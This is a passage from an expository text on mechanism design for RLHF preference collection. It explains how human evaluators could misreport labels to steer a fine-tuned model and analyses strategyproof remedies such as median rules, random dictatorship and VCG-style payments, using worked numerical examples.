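Iris has a reason to be honest only if she believes the developer will follow the announced formula, but developers seldom announce one. Lambert's account of confidential labelling instructions suggests that outsiders learn little about the process. Even publishing the training code would not fully reveal the formula, because according to the Stanford chapter, the voting rule implicit in preference training changes with the pairs the developer samples and the people who label them.

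The revelation principle can still hold when the developer keeps the rule for using evaluators' answers secret. If the rule is fixed and evaluators' beliefs about it are right on average, their uncertainty is one more thing to average over. The principle fails if the developer can decide how to use the answers after seeing them.

Suppose Nadia needs two minutes for a comparison and her colleagues need four, and the developer pays everyone $1 per comparison. If the developer asks how long she needs and she tells the truth, it may halve her pay per comparison, and her earnings would fall from $30 an hour to $15. If it could commit to not using her answer this way, she would lose nothing by being honest. Since it can't, she has a reason to say four minutes.

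Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, examined this problem for a single participant. They found that the designer still needs to ask only a direct question, and that telling the truth is still one of the participant's best strategies, but the participant may not tell the truth every time. Nadia might sometimes say two minutes and sometimes four, so the developer would be unsure what an answer of four means.

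Even this weaker result fails with several participants, as Bester and Strausz indicate in a working paper on the same subject. Evans and Reiche (2008), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, showed that payments can restore the result in their setting, unless at least two participants have private information, as nearly all do in preference collection. Without commitment, the principle therefore fails outright, and a developer cannot assume that asking evaluators directly is as good as any other method.

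The designer must also keep reports confidential until everyone has answered. In Myerson's best mechanism, a seller who values the item at $0 is willing to be honest while the buyer's report is secret. If the seller learns that the buyer has reported $100, the seller would earn $50 by being honest, but five-sixths of $80, or about $67, by claiming a value of $80. Evaluators who see their colleagues' labels before giving their own could also gain by misreporting if the mechanism is only Bayesian incentive compatible.

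### Predicting what evaluators would have done

A designer who plays on people's behalf has to know how they would have played. Suppose Iris and Jonas both have an ideal of 3 and would have set the slider to it, producing a setting of 3. The developer, wrongly expecting them to exaggerate, asks for their ideals and enters an exaggerated 1 for each. Each now loses 4 instead of nothing.

The theorem can hold even when people aren't perfectly rational. Rubbini shows that it extends to *cursed equilibrium*, in which people underestimate how much others' behaviour depends on what those others know. It also holds in some *level-k* models, in which people think only a fixed number of steps ahead. But it fails in level-k models where the designer can't influence the behaviour that people's reasoning starts from.

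The Bayesian version of the revelation principle can also fail when participants distort probabilities as they weigh uncertain outcomes. Phade and Anantharam (2021) give an example in *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents*. They recover a form of the principle by having the designer send each participant a private message before asking for a report.

So evaluators' mistakes do less damage if the developer can predict them. Prediction is hard when contractors have never seen the training rule, know nothing about the other contractors and get no feedback on how past labels changed the model. Such contractors have little chance to reach an equilibrium through learning, and the developer has little evidence about which model of behaviour fits them.

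### When a false report has a cost of its own

The theorem also assumes that participants can imitate any type without effort. A nurse can hide her training from a data vendor, but somebody without a nursing licence can't easily produce one. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont analysed such one-way restrictions in 1986, under the name *partial verification*, and worked out when the revelation principle still holds. More generally, a false report may be possible but burdensome for reasons outside the designer's rules, such as the time it takes to fake a skill. A fine for a detected lie doesn't violate the assumption, because it is a payment and so belongs to the mechanism.

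*The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives a simple case in which the principle fails. Beth wants to buy a crate of produce if it is fresh or decent, but not if it is rotten. Pam, the seller, knows which it is, and a sale is worth 20 to her. She can use dyes and scents to make decent produce look fresh or rotten produce look decent, each at a cost of 10, or to make rotten produce look fresh at a cost of 30.

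If Beth accepts every crate that doesn't look rotten, Pam will pay 10 to make a rotten crate look decent and come out 10 ahead. So Beth should accept only crates that look fresh. Pam will then spend 10 to make a decent crate look fresh, but she won't spend 30 to do the same for a rotten one. Beth gets exactly the crates she wants, but only because Pam disguises the decent ones. For Pam to present decent crates as they are, Beth would have to accept crates that look decent, and Pam would then disguise rotten crates as decent.

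A developer's entry test for evaluators can work in the same way. Suppose the developer wants to hire experts and competent generalists but not people who guess, and applicants can raise their scores by learning tricks for the test. If a generalist can reach an expert's score with a weekend of practice and a guesser would need months, the right pass mark may be an expert's score. Generalists will then practise and get in by looking better than they are. An honest test, which sets the pass mark at a generalist's natural score so that qualified applicants don't need to practise, might let in guessers who practise for a weekend.

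In theory, the designer can restore honesty by first asking participants for their type, which costs nothing to state, and then telling them which costly signal to send. Pam would admit that her crate was decent, and Beth would tell her to make it look fresh. But Kephart points out that this is little use to a designer searching for a good mechanism, since it leaves open the hard part, which is deciding what signal each type should send. In the later journal version, Kephart and Conitzer (2021) set out conditions under which a designer can still concentrate on truthful mechanisms. A developer who hasn't checked such conditions cannot assume that the best scheme is an honest one.

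Kephart's model places a burden only on false reports. In ordinary labelling, the more important burden is on honest reports, because honest labelling takes more effort than guessing. Myerson's extended version of the principle can handle this if reading is treated as a hidden action. The mechanism must then make both reading and honest reporting worthwhile for the labeller.

### Types that nobody can write down

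Even a willing evaluator who fully trusts the developer could not report her whole type. Suppose a model might give 1,000 different outputs to a single prompt. Even an efficient sorting method needs at least about 8,500 pairwise comparisons to rank them all. At a minute each, that is more than 140 hours of work for every prompt, and the ranking would not show how much better one output is than another.

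An evaluator may also not know her preferences until she works them out. In *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, Larson and Sandholm study participants who must gather or process information to determine what they want, and who therefore choose strategically both what to think about and what to report. An evaluator makes the first kind of choice whenever she decides which of two long answers to read closely.

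The revelation principle still holds if the only problem is that nobody can state a full type. A direct mechanism is a mathematical device for finding out what is possible, and impossibility results proved with it remain valid even though a developer can't run one with real evaluators.

The theorem can fail when participants lack the computing power to find their best strategy. Conitzer proves this with a result that he and Tuomas Sandholm used in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (2004). In everyday terms, a designer must choose a committee of a given size from a group in which some pairs have quarrelled. One participant either wants a particular committee or gains 1 from any committee free of quarrels. A second participant gains 2 from any committee that contains a quarrel. Finding a quarrel-free committee is an *NP-complete* problem, which means that nobody knows a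 method that solves every large case quickly.

The best honest mechanism has to find a quarrel-free committee whenever the first participant reports having no favourite and such a committee exists. Otherwise that participant could find one and falsely claim it as a favourite. Suppose the designer instead picks a committee with a quarrel whenever the first participant reports having no favourite. If a participant with no favourite can find a quarrel-free committee, they will lie to get it, and total welfare will be 1, the same as under the honest mechanism. If they can't find one, they will tell the truth, and total welfare will be 2. The mechanism that allows lying is never worse than the best honest one, is sometimes better, and spares the designer the hard computation.

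The difficulty of calculating a manipulation may give fine-tuning only limited protection. Few evaluators could calculate which false labels would push a reward model in the direction they want, so perhaps many will label honestly even under a rule that is not strategyproof. However, an NP-complete problem may be hard only in its worst cases, and Conitzer also proves a result suggesting that voting rules which are usually hard to manipulate are unlikely to exist. Some manipulation needs hardly any calculation. Iris only had to notice that the developer would average her answer with someone else's, and then move the slider from 3 to 1.

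## Honest reporting without payments: how evaluators can steer a model, and the limits of preventing it

Iris could pull the caution slider towards her ideal by entering 1 when she wanted 3. Evaluators who compare outputs can do much the same with their labels if they care how the finished model behaves. If the developer neither pays them for their answers nor charges them for their influence, they can gain only from how the model turns out. The developer can then keep them honest only by choosing the right rule for turning labels into a model.

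### How one evaluator cancels out another

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a small example. Two evaluators, here called Lena and Omar, judge outputs by two features, say warmth and detail. Lena cares only about warmth, so her weights are (1, 0). Omar cares only about detail, so his are (0, 1). The model can produce output a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or b, with features (3/4, 0). The developer estimates each evaluator's weights from that person's labels and trains the model to produce the output with the higher average score.

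| | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| Lena, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Omar, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average if both are honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Lena, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Average after Lena's lie | 1/4 | 3/8 |

If Lena and Omar both label honestly, the model produces a. If Lena labels as though she disliked detail, with weights of (1, −1), it produces b. Her score under her true weights then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, Omar's falls from 1/2 to 0, and the true average falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

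The lie is hard to spot because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, an honest Lena chooses b over a 56% of the time, and the false weights raise this only to 68%. Scaling everyone's reported weights to the same length wouldn't stop her, because her false weights would become (0.71, −0.71) and b's total would still be higher than a's, at 0.53 to 0.50.

Lena's false weights and Omar's true ones add up to (1, 0), Lena's true weights, so her lie cancels out his influence. To do this, she needs to know roughly what he wants. Suppose his weights were instead (0, 1/2) and the choice was between a and an output c with features (0.4, −1/2). Honest labels would lead to a, but the same lie would lead to c, and Lena would get 0.4 instead of 1/2.

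MaxMin-RLHF is meant to protect minorities by choosing the output whose lowest value to any evaluator is highest. Lena can exploit this by pretending that a is bad for her. Suppose Omar's weights are (1/2, 1/2). If both report honestly, the method chooses a, which gives each of them 1/2, over b, which would give Omar only 3/8. If Lena instead reports (1, −1), a appears to give her 0, so the method chooses b and she gets 3/4.

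Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single dishonest evaluator can make the welfare-maximising method almost arbitrarily bad. In a numerical version of their construction, ten evaluators have the weights (1, 0, 0), an eleventh has (0, 1, 0), and nobody cares about the third feature. Output a has features (0.99, 0, 0) and output b has (0, 0.01, 0.995). Honest reports lead to output a, with a total score of 9.9, but the eleventh evaluator gets nothing from it. He therefore reports (0, 0, 10), which raises the reported total for b to 9.95. The model then produces b, and the true total falls to 0.01, all of which goes to the eleventh evaluator.

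This damage depends on the developer accepting reported weights ten times as strong as anyone's real ones. Capping the strength of reported weights would limit the damage, but evaluators could still steer the model, as Lena's example shows.

### Pooled labels as a points vote

In these examples the developer knows who gave each label. Standard training pools all labels and fits a single reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the evaluator's identity or the standard they applied (for example, helpfulness or harmlessness).

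They prove that pooled training with hidden context ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, a measure from a well-known voting rule:

Borda count of A = average, over the other outputs, of the probability that an evaluator prefers A

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs that the developer picks uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of utility each from having to read about it, while the other 20% gain 20 each. Mentioning the grant raises utility by an average of 3.2 per user. But users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan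 and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank outputs by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone, because the labels don't record how strongly people feel.

They also point out that the Borda count gives evaluators a reason to misreport, as voting theorists have long known. Suppose five evaluators each compare every pair among four outputs, producing 30 labels. Three rank the outputs A, B, C, D from best to worst, and two rank them B, A, C, D. If everyone is honest, A wins 13 of its 15 comparisons and B wins 12, so A gets the highest score. If one of B's supporters falsely labels A as worse than C and D, A drops to 11 wins and B comes first. These two false labels change the winner, even though the evaluator compares A with B honestly.

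*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) observes that in practice each comparison usually has at most one label. Every pair then has a clear winner in the data, and an output that beats all the others gets the highest score. The paper shows that a developer with several labels per pair can get the same result by replacing each pair's labels with the majority's choice before training. The lie in the example would then fail, because A still beats B by three to two and the other outputs by four to one.

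But when each pair gets only one label, a single evaluator decides the majority. If one of B's supporters receives the pairs A–C and A–D, the same two lies leave A with at most one win, while B beats both C and D.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that pooled training is strategyproof if evaluators always choose the output they prefer, with no random variation, and if users' questions resemble those in the training data. This seems to contradict the Borda argument, but the two results assume different things about how the finished model behaves. In the 2026 paper, the model gives everyone the same expected utility as one that picks an evaluator at random for each question and follows that person's choice. If 70% of evaluators prefer A to B, A has a 70% chance of being chosen. If an evaluator who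 prefers A labels B as better, that can only reduce A's chance.

The Borda argument instead concerns a model that always produces the highest-scoring output, so a slight change in the scores can reverse its behaviour. Developers get closer to such a model when they optimise hard and only lightly penalise moving away from the starting model. More generally, the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that fine-tuning with a reward model that has good aggregation properties does not necessarily produce a model that has them.

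Random variation in labels also brings back a reason to exaggerate. Under the Bradley-Terry definition of honesty, someone with a mild preference for A chooses it perhaps 56% of the time. If the model follows a randomly chosen evaluator, that person would do better to choose A every time.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the option one likes less can only help it win. A developer might hope to find a rule that works as well for many outputs. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that there is no satisfactory one:

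*If voters may rank the options in any order, and at least three different options can win, then every strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.*

Because of the revelation principle, more elaborate ballots don't help. Gibbard later extended the analysis to rules that use chance. In the form that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, a strategyproof rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and *duples*, rules that can only choose between two fixed options. For example, the designer could roll a die to decide whose favourite wins, or draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them.

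Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to derive a limit on training by showing that every strategyproof training method contains a strategyproof voting rule. They take a single prompt with several possible outputs and give each output its own feature, so an evaluator's weights can express any ranking. Each evaluator puts a weight of 1 on their favourite output, just under 1 on their second choice, and close to 0 on the rest. With these weights, the method turns rankings into a choice of output, so the theorem applies to it.

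Suppose there are ten evaluators and the method doesn't use chance. If it can choose between only two outputs, it will do very badly when everyone prefers the same two other outputs. If it can choose among more than two, it must be a dictatorship. Suppose the dictator ranks a first and b second, while the other nine rank b first and a last. The method picks a, which is worth a total of 1, although b is worth almost 10. With k evaluators, the same construction limits the method to about 1/k of the best possible welfare.

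Choosing the rule at random doesn't improve this worst case. Suppose each of the ten evaluators has a different favourite, but all have the same second choice. That compromise is worth almost 10 in total, and each favourite only about 1. A lottery over dictatorships never picks the compromise, because it always picks somebody's favourite. A duple could pick it, but only if it is one of the two outputs that duple covers. If hundreds of outputs could be the compromise, there is at least one that the lottery would almost never pick, and the worst case is when that output is the compromise.

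With 1,000 evaluators, ensuring honesty would reduce welfare by 99.9% only if the evaluators had 1,000 different favourites, all agreed on a second choice that they liked almost as much, and found everything else nearly worthless. If they broadly agreed, even a dictator's favourite would suit most of them. But the bound does mean that no strategyproof method can be close to the best for every possible population. To do better, a developer has to know something about which preferences evaluators can have.

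### Medians and single-peaked preferences

Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie along a line and each person has one ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Hervé Moulin published a classic analysis of strategyproof rules for such preferences in 1980. The simplest of these rules picks the median of the reported ideal points.

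Suppose a third evaluator, Karim, joins Iris and Jonas at the caution slider. Their ideals are 3 for Iris, 4 for Karim and 7 for Jonas. If the developer uses the mean, honest answers give a setting of 4.67, and Iris can lower it to 3.67 by entering 0. If the developer uses the median, the setting is 4 whether Iris enters 3 or 0. She can change it only by entering a number above 4, which would move the setting further from her ideal.

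Single-peakedness is often a reasonable assumption for a scale such as caution or length, but it can fail. When a question is risky, for example, an evaluator might prefer both a full answer and an outright refusal to a vague half-answer. That evaluator's preferences have two peaks, and the median rule may give them a reason to lie.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Outputs have many features, and a developer sees labels rather than ideal points. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to this setting with an algorithm called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It works as follows:

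1. For each evaluator separately, find the weights that make that person's labels most probable.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a margin of error containing all the weights that fit the labels reasonably well.
3. Pick one set of weights from each evaluator's margin and take the median for each feature. Every possible pick gives a median, so this produces a whole set of them.
4. For each model that training could produce, calculate its expected score under the least favourable median in the set.
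5. Choose the model for which this worst score is highest.

The last two steps are the pessimistic part. They keep the developer from choosing a model that looks good only because the labels provide little information about it.

The guarantee of honesty depends on the *hyperrectangle* assumption that the developer can raise or lower each feature of the model's behaviour without affecting the others. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature whose median weight is positive and as little as possible of every feature whose median weight is negative, so only the signs of the medians matter. Suppose Lena likes warmth. If its median weight is positive, the model is already as warm as possible. If it is negative even with her honest report, the median belongs to someone who dislikes warmth, and exaggerating how much she likes it won't move the median.

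This is a strong assumption. In the original example, it would require an output with features (3/4, 1/2), as warm as b and as detailed as a. Lena and Omar would then have nothing to disagree about. Real features often conflict, as brevity does with completeness.

Without the assumption, taking the median weight on each feature no longer guarantees honest reports. Suppose only a and b are available and three evaluators have the weights (1, 0.3), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0). The medians are 0.5 and 0.3, so a scores 0.40, b scores 0.375, and the model produces a. The first evaluator prefers b. If she falsely reports that she doesn't care about detail, giving her weights as (1, 0), the median weight on detail drops to 0, b wins, and her own score rises from 0.65 to 0.75.

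Even with the assumption, the rule is exactly strategyproof only if evaluators report their weights directly. If they give labels, it is approximately so. Suppose Lena has a weight of just 0.1 on warmth and labels 100 pairs in which one output is warmer by a full unit. If honest, she chooses the warmer output 52.5% of the time, and there is a 27% chance that she will choose it in fewer than 50 pairs. The developer would then estimate that she dislikes warmth. She can avoid this risk by choosing the warmer output every time. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

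gain from lying ≤ constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, k the number of evaluators, n the number of labels from each, and δ the small probability that the bound fails. The coverage factor κ (kappa) is large if the evaluator's comparisons say little about some of the models that training could produce. To cut the maximum gain by half, a developer needs four times as many labels from each evaluator.

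The bound on lost welfare, compared with the best possible model, has two parts:

lost welfare ≤ constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here κ* measures only how well the labels cover the best model. The bound also holds if evaluators exaggerate in ways that are never worse for them than honesty. They may overstate the strength of a preference, as Lena did, but they have no reason to reverse its direction. Overstatement makes the signs easier to estimate.

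The part with k under the square root is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as evaluators are added. In the proof, evaluators' weights are independent draws from one distribution with few extreme values. But the median of many draws approaches their average only if the distribution's median and mean are equal, as in a symmetric distribution. The distribution in the Pell Grant example is far from symmetric. The median user mildly dislikes the information, so a median rule leaves it out no matter how many users the developer asks.

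The other part grows with the number of evaluators, because each adds estimation error. If we ignore the logarithm, doubling the number of evaluators requires four times as many labels from each to keep this part constant, or eight times as many in total. The method therefore suits a modest group of evaluators who each give many labels. It also requires the developer to know who gave each label, and an anonymous user with several accounts could cast several votes in the median.

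### Taking influence away from inaccurate evaluators

A developer who works with the same evaluators for a long time can also make their future influence depend on how they have answered so far. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a scheme of this kind that runs in rounds, perhaps weekly. In each round, evaluators look at pairs of outputs and report how likely it is that the first is preferable. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports, trains the model on it, releases the model to customers, and observes which outputs they actually preferred. It then multiplies each evaluator's weight by

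1 − α × (average squared error of the evaluator's reports)

where α controls how much errors count. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer A. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 1 to pull the average towards A raises it to 0.30, and a noncommittal 0.5 raises it to 0.25. Honesty preserves the most influence.

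Hao and Duan measure performance by *regret*, the extra squared error compared with always following the evaluator who turns out to be the most accurate. Under their scheme, total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, so running it for four times as many rounds roughly halves the bound on average regret per round. If all evaluators have equal weight, average regret does not shrink towards zero.

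Hao and Duan also find that the median fails in their setting, although it worked for Iris. Iris cares where the slider ends up, whereas each of their evaluators wants to be the person whose number the developer uses. In equilibrium, the evaluators all report the same number, which may not be what any of them believes. Whether a rule is strategyproof thus depends on what evaluators want as well as on how the rule combines their answers.

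The reweighting scheme has the same weakness, since its proof of honesty assumes that evaluators want only to keep their weight. An evaluator who cares about the model might give up some future influence to steer it now, and in the last round has no future influence to lose. The scheme also measures accuracy against customers' choices, so evaluators keep their weight by predicting what customers like. An evaluator who honestly reports an unusual taste will look inaccurate and be given less weight. This is reasonable if the developer wants predictions, but not if it wants evaluators' own preferences to count.

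Hao and Duan tested the scheme in simulations on summaries of Reddit posts, with randomly generated evaluators and customer preferences. The results match the mathematics but don't show how people would respond. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) addresses a similar problem for services such as navigation apps, and criticises most existing methods of adjusting workers' weights for ignoring that workers may misreport.

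### Letting a random evaluator decide

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside how preferences are estimated and ask which rules would be strategyproof if evaluators reported their weights directly. They adapt a general test that uses *menus*. An evaluator's menu is the set of outcomes they can bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's stays the same. A rule is strategyproof if and only if every evaluator always gets their favourite outcome from a menu that depends only on the others' reports.

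In the slider example, when Karim enters 4 and Jonas enters 7, the median rule gives Iris a menu of all settings from 4 to 7. If she reports honestly, she gets 4, the setting on the menu she likes best. Under the mean, her menu runs from 3.67 to 7, but an honest report gets her 4.67 when she would prefer 3.67.

*Voting by issues* is one family of rules that passes the test. For each question that users might ask, the developer holds a separate vote on which output to give, and extra support for an output must never make it less likely. Evaluators report only which output they prefer, so they can't exaggerate, and a false vote on one question doesn't affect any other.

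Wojtowicz and colleagues' main example is *random dictatorship*. The developer fixes each evaluator's probability of being chosen in advance, draws one evaluator, and uses the model that this person would like best. Only the chosen evaluator's report affects the outcome, so no one can gain by reporting dishonestly. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model with suitably random answers can give every evaluator the same expected utility as the draw would, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. The developer therefore doesn't have to hold an actual draw or train a separate model for each evaluator.

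Like the Borda count, random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose nine evaluators prefer A to B by 0.1 each and one prefers B by 10. In total, B is better by 9.1, but the model produces A 90% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues make the imbalance more extreme to prove there is no limit to how much worse random dictatorship can be than the best model. Their result is more pessimistic than the 1/k bound because they let the strength of preferences vary without limit.

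They then calculated the loss for real preferences on four subjects: who should receive a kidney, where to send donated food, whom a self-driving car should spare, and which of two AI responses is better. For the AI responses, they used 2,387 people's choices from the Community Alignment dataset. In all four, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, since a majority with weak preferences rarely faced a small minority with very strong ones. In the Community Alignment data, random dictatorship would still have left some people worse off than a model that chose at random, but so would standard training and the welfare-maximising model.

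These results are encouraging for a rule with such a bad worst case, but they depend on describing each AI response by only 15 features and assuming that people's utility is a weighted sum of them. The participants also had no chance to influence a model by lying, so we can't tell from the data whether they would have answered honestly under the rule. Randomness is also risky in a chatbot. If 5% of evaluators prefer a dangerous answer to a medical question, a model that follows a randomly chosen evaluator will give that answer 5% of the time.

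The classical theorems that single out random dictatorship allow for more varied preferences than weighted sums of features, so it isn't the only option. But nobody has fully described the strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this a long-standing open problem even for lotteries over a short list of options.

### How much influence and knowledge one evaluator has

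Lena was one of two evaluators and knew roughly what the other wanted. Most contractors supply a tiny share of the labels and know little about the other evaluators, so working out a clever lie would not be worth their time.

An evaluator can have much more influence on a narrow subject. Suppose a dataset has only 100 comparisons between two ways of answering a question about a disputed election. One evaluator supplies 20 of them, and the other 80 labels split evenly. If she honestly favours answer A by 12 labels to 8, the total is 52 to 48. With a light penalty (τ = 0.1) and two answers that start out equally likely, the tuned model gives A 69% of the time. If she chooses A in all 20 comparisons, the total is 60 to 40, and the model gives A 98% of the time. She doesn't need to know anything about the other evaluators to do this. A group that agrees to label the same way could have a similar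 effect on a larger dataset.

There is little evidence that evaluators actually mislabel outputs to steer a model, and the work described here does not measure how often they do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what an evaluator could gain, and Siththaranjan and colleagues rely on results from voting theory about the Borda count. Hao and Duan support their premise with analogies from outside preference-based fine-tuning. People who rate things on a scale from 0 to 10 may give extreme scores to pull the average towards their own view, and weather forecasters tend to overstate the chance of rain, which is known as "wet bias". Hao and Duan interpret this bias as an attempt to gain influence, but forecasters may simply expect more complaints about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine.

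Such behaviour would also be hard to detect, since a false label looks like an honest difference in taste. Developers can at least test their own training rule by simulating evaluators and searching for false labels that benefit the evaluator who gives them. Researchers already run similar tests on auctions run by neural networks, but An and Du warn that a weak search can miss profitable lies and make a mechanism look more resistant to lying than it is.

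## Charging participants for their influence on the model

The median rule and random dictatorship give up some social welfare to keep evaluators honest. If participants can pay, a developer can avoid this by training the model that maximises welfare according to the reports and charging each participant for the loss their report causes the others. This charge is called the VCG payment, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed the idea in papers published between 1961 and 1973.

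The bicycle auction works this way. If Ana had not bid, Ben would have won a bicycle worth 40 to him. Ana pays 40 because Ben loses that value when she bids, while Carla loses nothing, since she would not have won either way. The same calculation works for a decision that affects everybody, such as how to fine-tune a model that several organisations will share.

### A price for moving a shared model

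Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply VCG payments to fine-tuning. Their participants are groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city, that share one model because separate ones would cost too much. Each group reports its size, w, and a reward model that gives every output a reward of zero or more. All groups use a common scale, for instance one on which each group's highest reward is 1. A group member's value for a model, v, is the average reward of the model's outputs. The provider trains the model that maximises

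total = sum of w × v over all groups − penalty for moving away from the initial model

and charges each group

payment = (highest total the others could have had without this group) − (total for the others under the model actually trained).

The total for the others leaves out the group's own value but still subtracts the penalty. Economists call a payment calculated this way an *affine maximiser payment*. It extends VCG to objectives with a fixed extra term, here the penalty.

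Suppose two hospitals, Northside and Southside, each count as a group of size 1. The model can produce output A or output B, which are equally likely at first, and the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a weight of 1. Northside's true rewards are 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and Southside's are 0 for A and 1 for B. Northside is considering reporting a reward of 0 for B.

| | Northside reports (1, 0.5), the truth | Northside reports (1, 0) |
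|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| Northside's true value | 0.689 | 0.750 |
| Southside's value | 0.622 | 0.500 |
| Penalty | 0.030 | 0 |
| Southside's value minus the penalty | 0.592 | 0.500 |
| Northside's payment | 0.028 | 0.120 |
| Northside's value minus its payment | 0.661 | 0.630 |

With honest reports, the rewards add up to 1 for A and 1.5 for B, which makes B about 1.65 times as likely as A. Without Northside, the provider would have trained on Southside's rewards alone. A's probability would have been 0.269, and Southside's value minus the penalty would have been 0.620. Northside's payment is 0.620 minus the same quantity when the provider trains on both sets of rewards. The lie raises Northside's value by 0.061 but its payment by 0.092, so lying leaves Northside worse off.

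To see why this always works, subtract the payment formula from Northside's value:

utility of Northside = total for everybody under the trained model − highest total the others could have had without Northside

Northside's report cannot change the last term, so Northside wants the model with the highest total, calculated with its true rewards. The provider trains that model if Northside reports honestly. This is true whatever Southside reports, so the mechanism is strategyproof.

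In effect, Southside's report gives Northside a menu of models with a price on each. The model Southside would have had alone is free, the one that produces A 37.8% of the time costs 0.028, and the one that produces it half the time costs 0.120. Northside pays the same price for a model whichever report it uses to get it. If it reported its true rewards but claimed to be twice its size, the rewards would add up to 2 for each output, and it would again pay 0.120 for a model that produces A half the time.

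Sun and colleagues also prove individual rationality, meaning that an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. It also does at least as well as it would by staying out and using the others' model for free. Staying out would give Northside 0.634.

### Why the provider needs charges, and how little choice it has in setting them

Without payments, almost every group has a reason to lie. Sun and colleagues consider groups that prefer some outputs to others but assign every output a positive reward, and assume that the trained model gives every output a nonzero probability. Such a group can gain by understating its reward for the output it likes least, as Northside did, no matter what the others report.

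A group whose lowest reward is already zero can't do this, but a second theorem of Sun and colleagues gives a condition under which it can still gain by misreporting, and they argue that the condition will usually hold. For example, suppose training uses a KL penalty and a group's rewards for three outputs are 1, 0.5 and 0. If the group overstates its reward for the middle output, that output becomes more likely and the other two less likely. This helps the group if its average value from the model is below 0.5. If the average is above 0.5, the group gains by understating the reward instead, so honesty is best only when the average is exactly 0.5.

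The provider can't replace the affine maximiser payment with a simpler charge. Sun and colleagues prove *payment equivalence*, which means that any other payment rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy must charge each group the same amount, plus or minus a sum that doesn't depend on that group's own report. The theorem covers welfare-maximising training rules where a small change in the reported rewards changes the model only slightly, as with a KL penalty. Group sizes make the proof harder because they are whole numbers and can't vary gradually. Sun and colleagues connect different sizes through a group that likes all outputs equally, since the size of such a group doesn't affect the model.

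So the provider could add a flat fee, or a fee based on Southside's report, but it couldn't offer Northside a discount for reporting moderate preferences. If the provider promises that no honest group will ever pay more than the model is worth to it, even a flat fee must be close to zero for some reports by the other groups. The formula also doesn't tie the payments to the cost of training, so the 0.150 that Northside and Southside pay together may not cover it.

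The payment formula also needs an objective that is a sum of the groups' values. It doesn't apply to MaxMin-RLHF, whose objective depends only on the group that gets the least, or to Nash social welfare, which multiplies utilities together. For such objectives, the economist Jean-Charles Rochet's 1987 test, *cycle monotonicity*, determines whether any payments could make honesty a dominant strategy. The test covers cycles in which each of several possible types of one group imitates the next, and the last imitates the first. If these lies would raise the types' combined value from the model, no payment rule can deter all of them, because the changes in payment add up to zero around the cycle. Sun and colleagues describe checking this condition as complex.

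### Noisy rewards and imperfect training

A provider rarely works with the exact rewards that groups report. For example, it may estimate a group's value for a model from a sample of outputs. Sun and colleagues prove that if the reward used for each output differs from the reported one by at most e, a group of size w can gain at most 2 × w × e on average by misreporting its rewards. The factor of two appears because the error can make one model look up to w × e better for the group than it is, and another look worse by as much.

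With an error of 0.01, Northside could gain at most 0.02 by lying. With an error of 0.05, it could gain up to 0.1, which is more than the 0.031 it lost by lying in the example, so the bound is only reassuring when errors are small. The bound also doesn't cover lies about size.

Calculating the payments is expensive. The provider has to know what the others would have had without each group, which takes one extra training run per group, or eleven runs in all for ten groups. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

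- *Use saved versions of the model.* Developers usually save a model at several points during training. The provider can look among these for the one that would have been best for the others. This requires no extra training, and payments never become negative. But a group's report affects which versions exist, so honesty is no longer strictly guaranteed, although working out a profitable lie would be difficult.
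- *Stop the extra runs early.* The provider trains without the group, but only for a short time. The group's report has no effect on this run, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. However, the provider may end up paying the group. If the run without Northside stopped when A's probability was 0.40, Southside's total would be 0.580 instead of 0.620, and Northside's payment would be −0.012.

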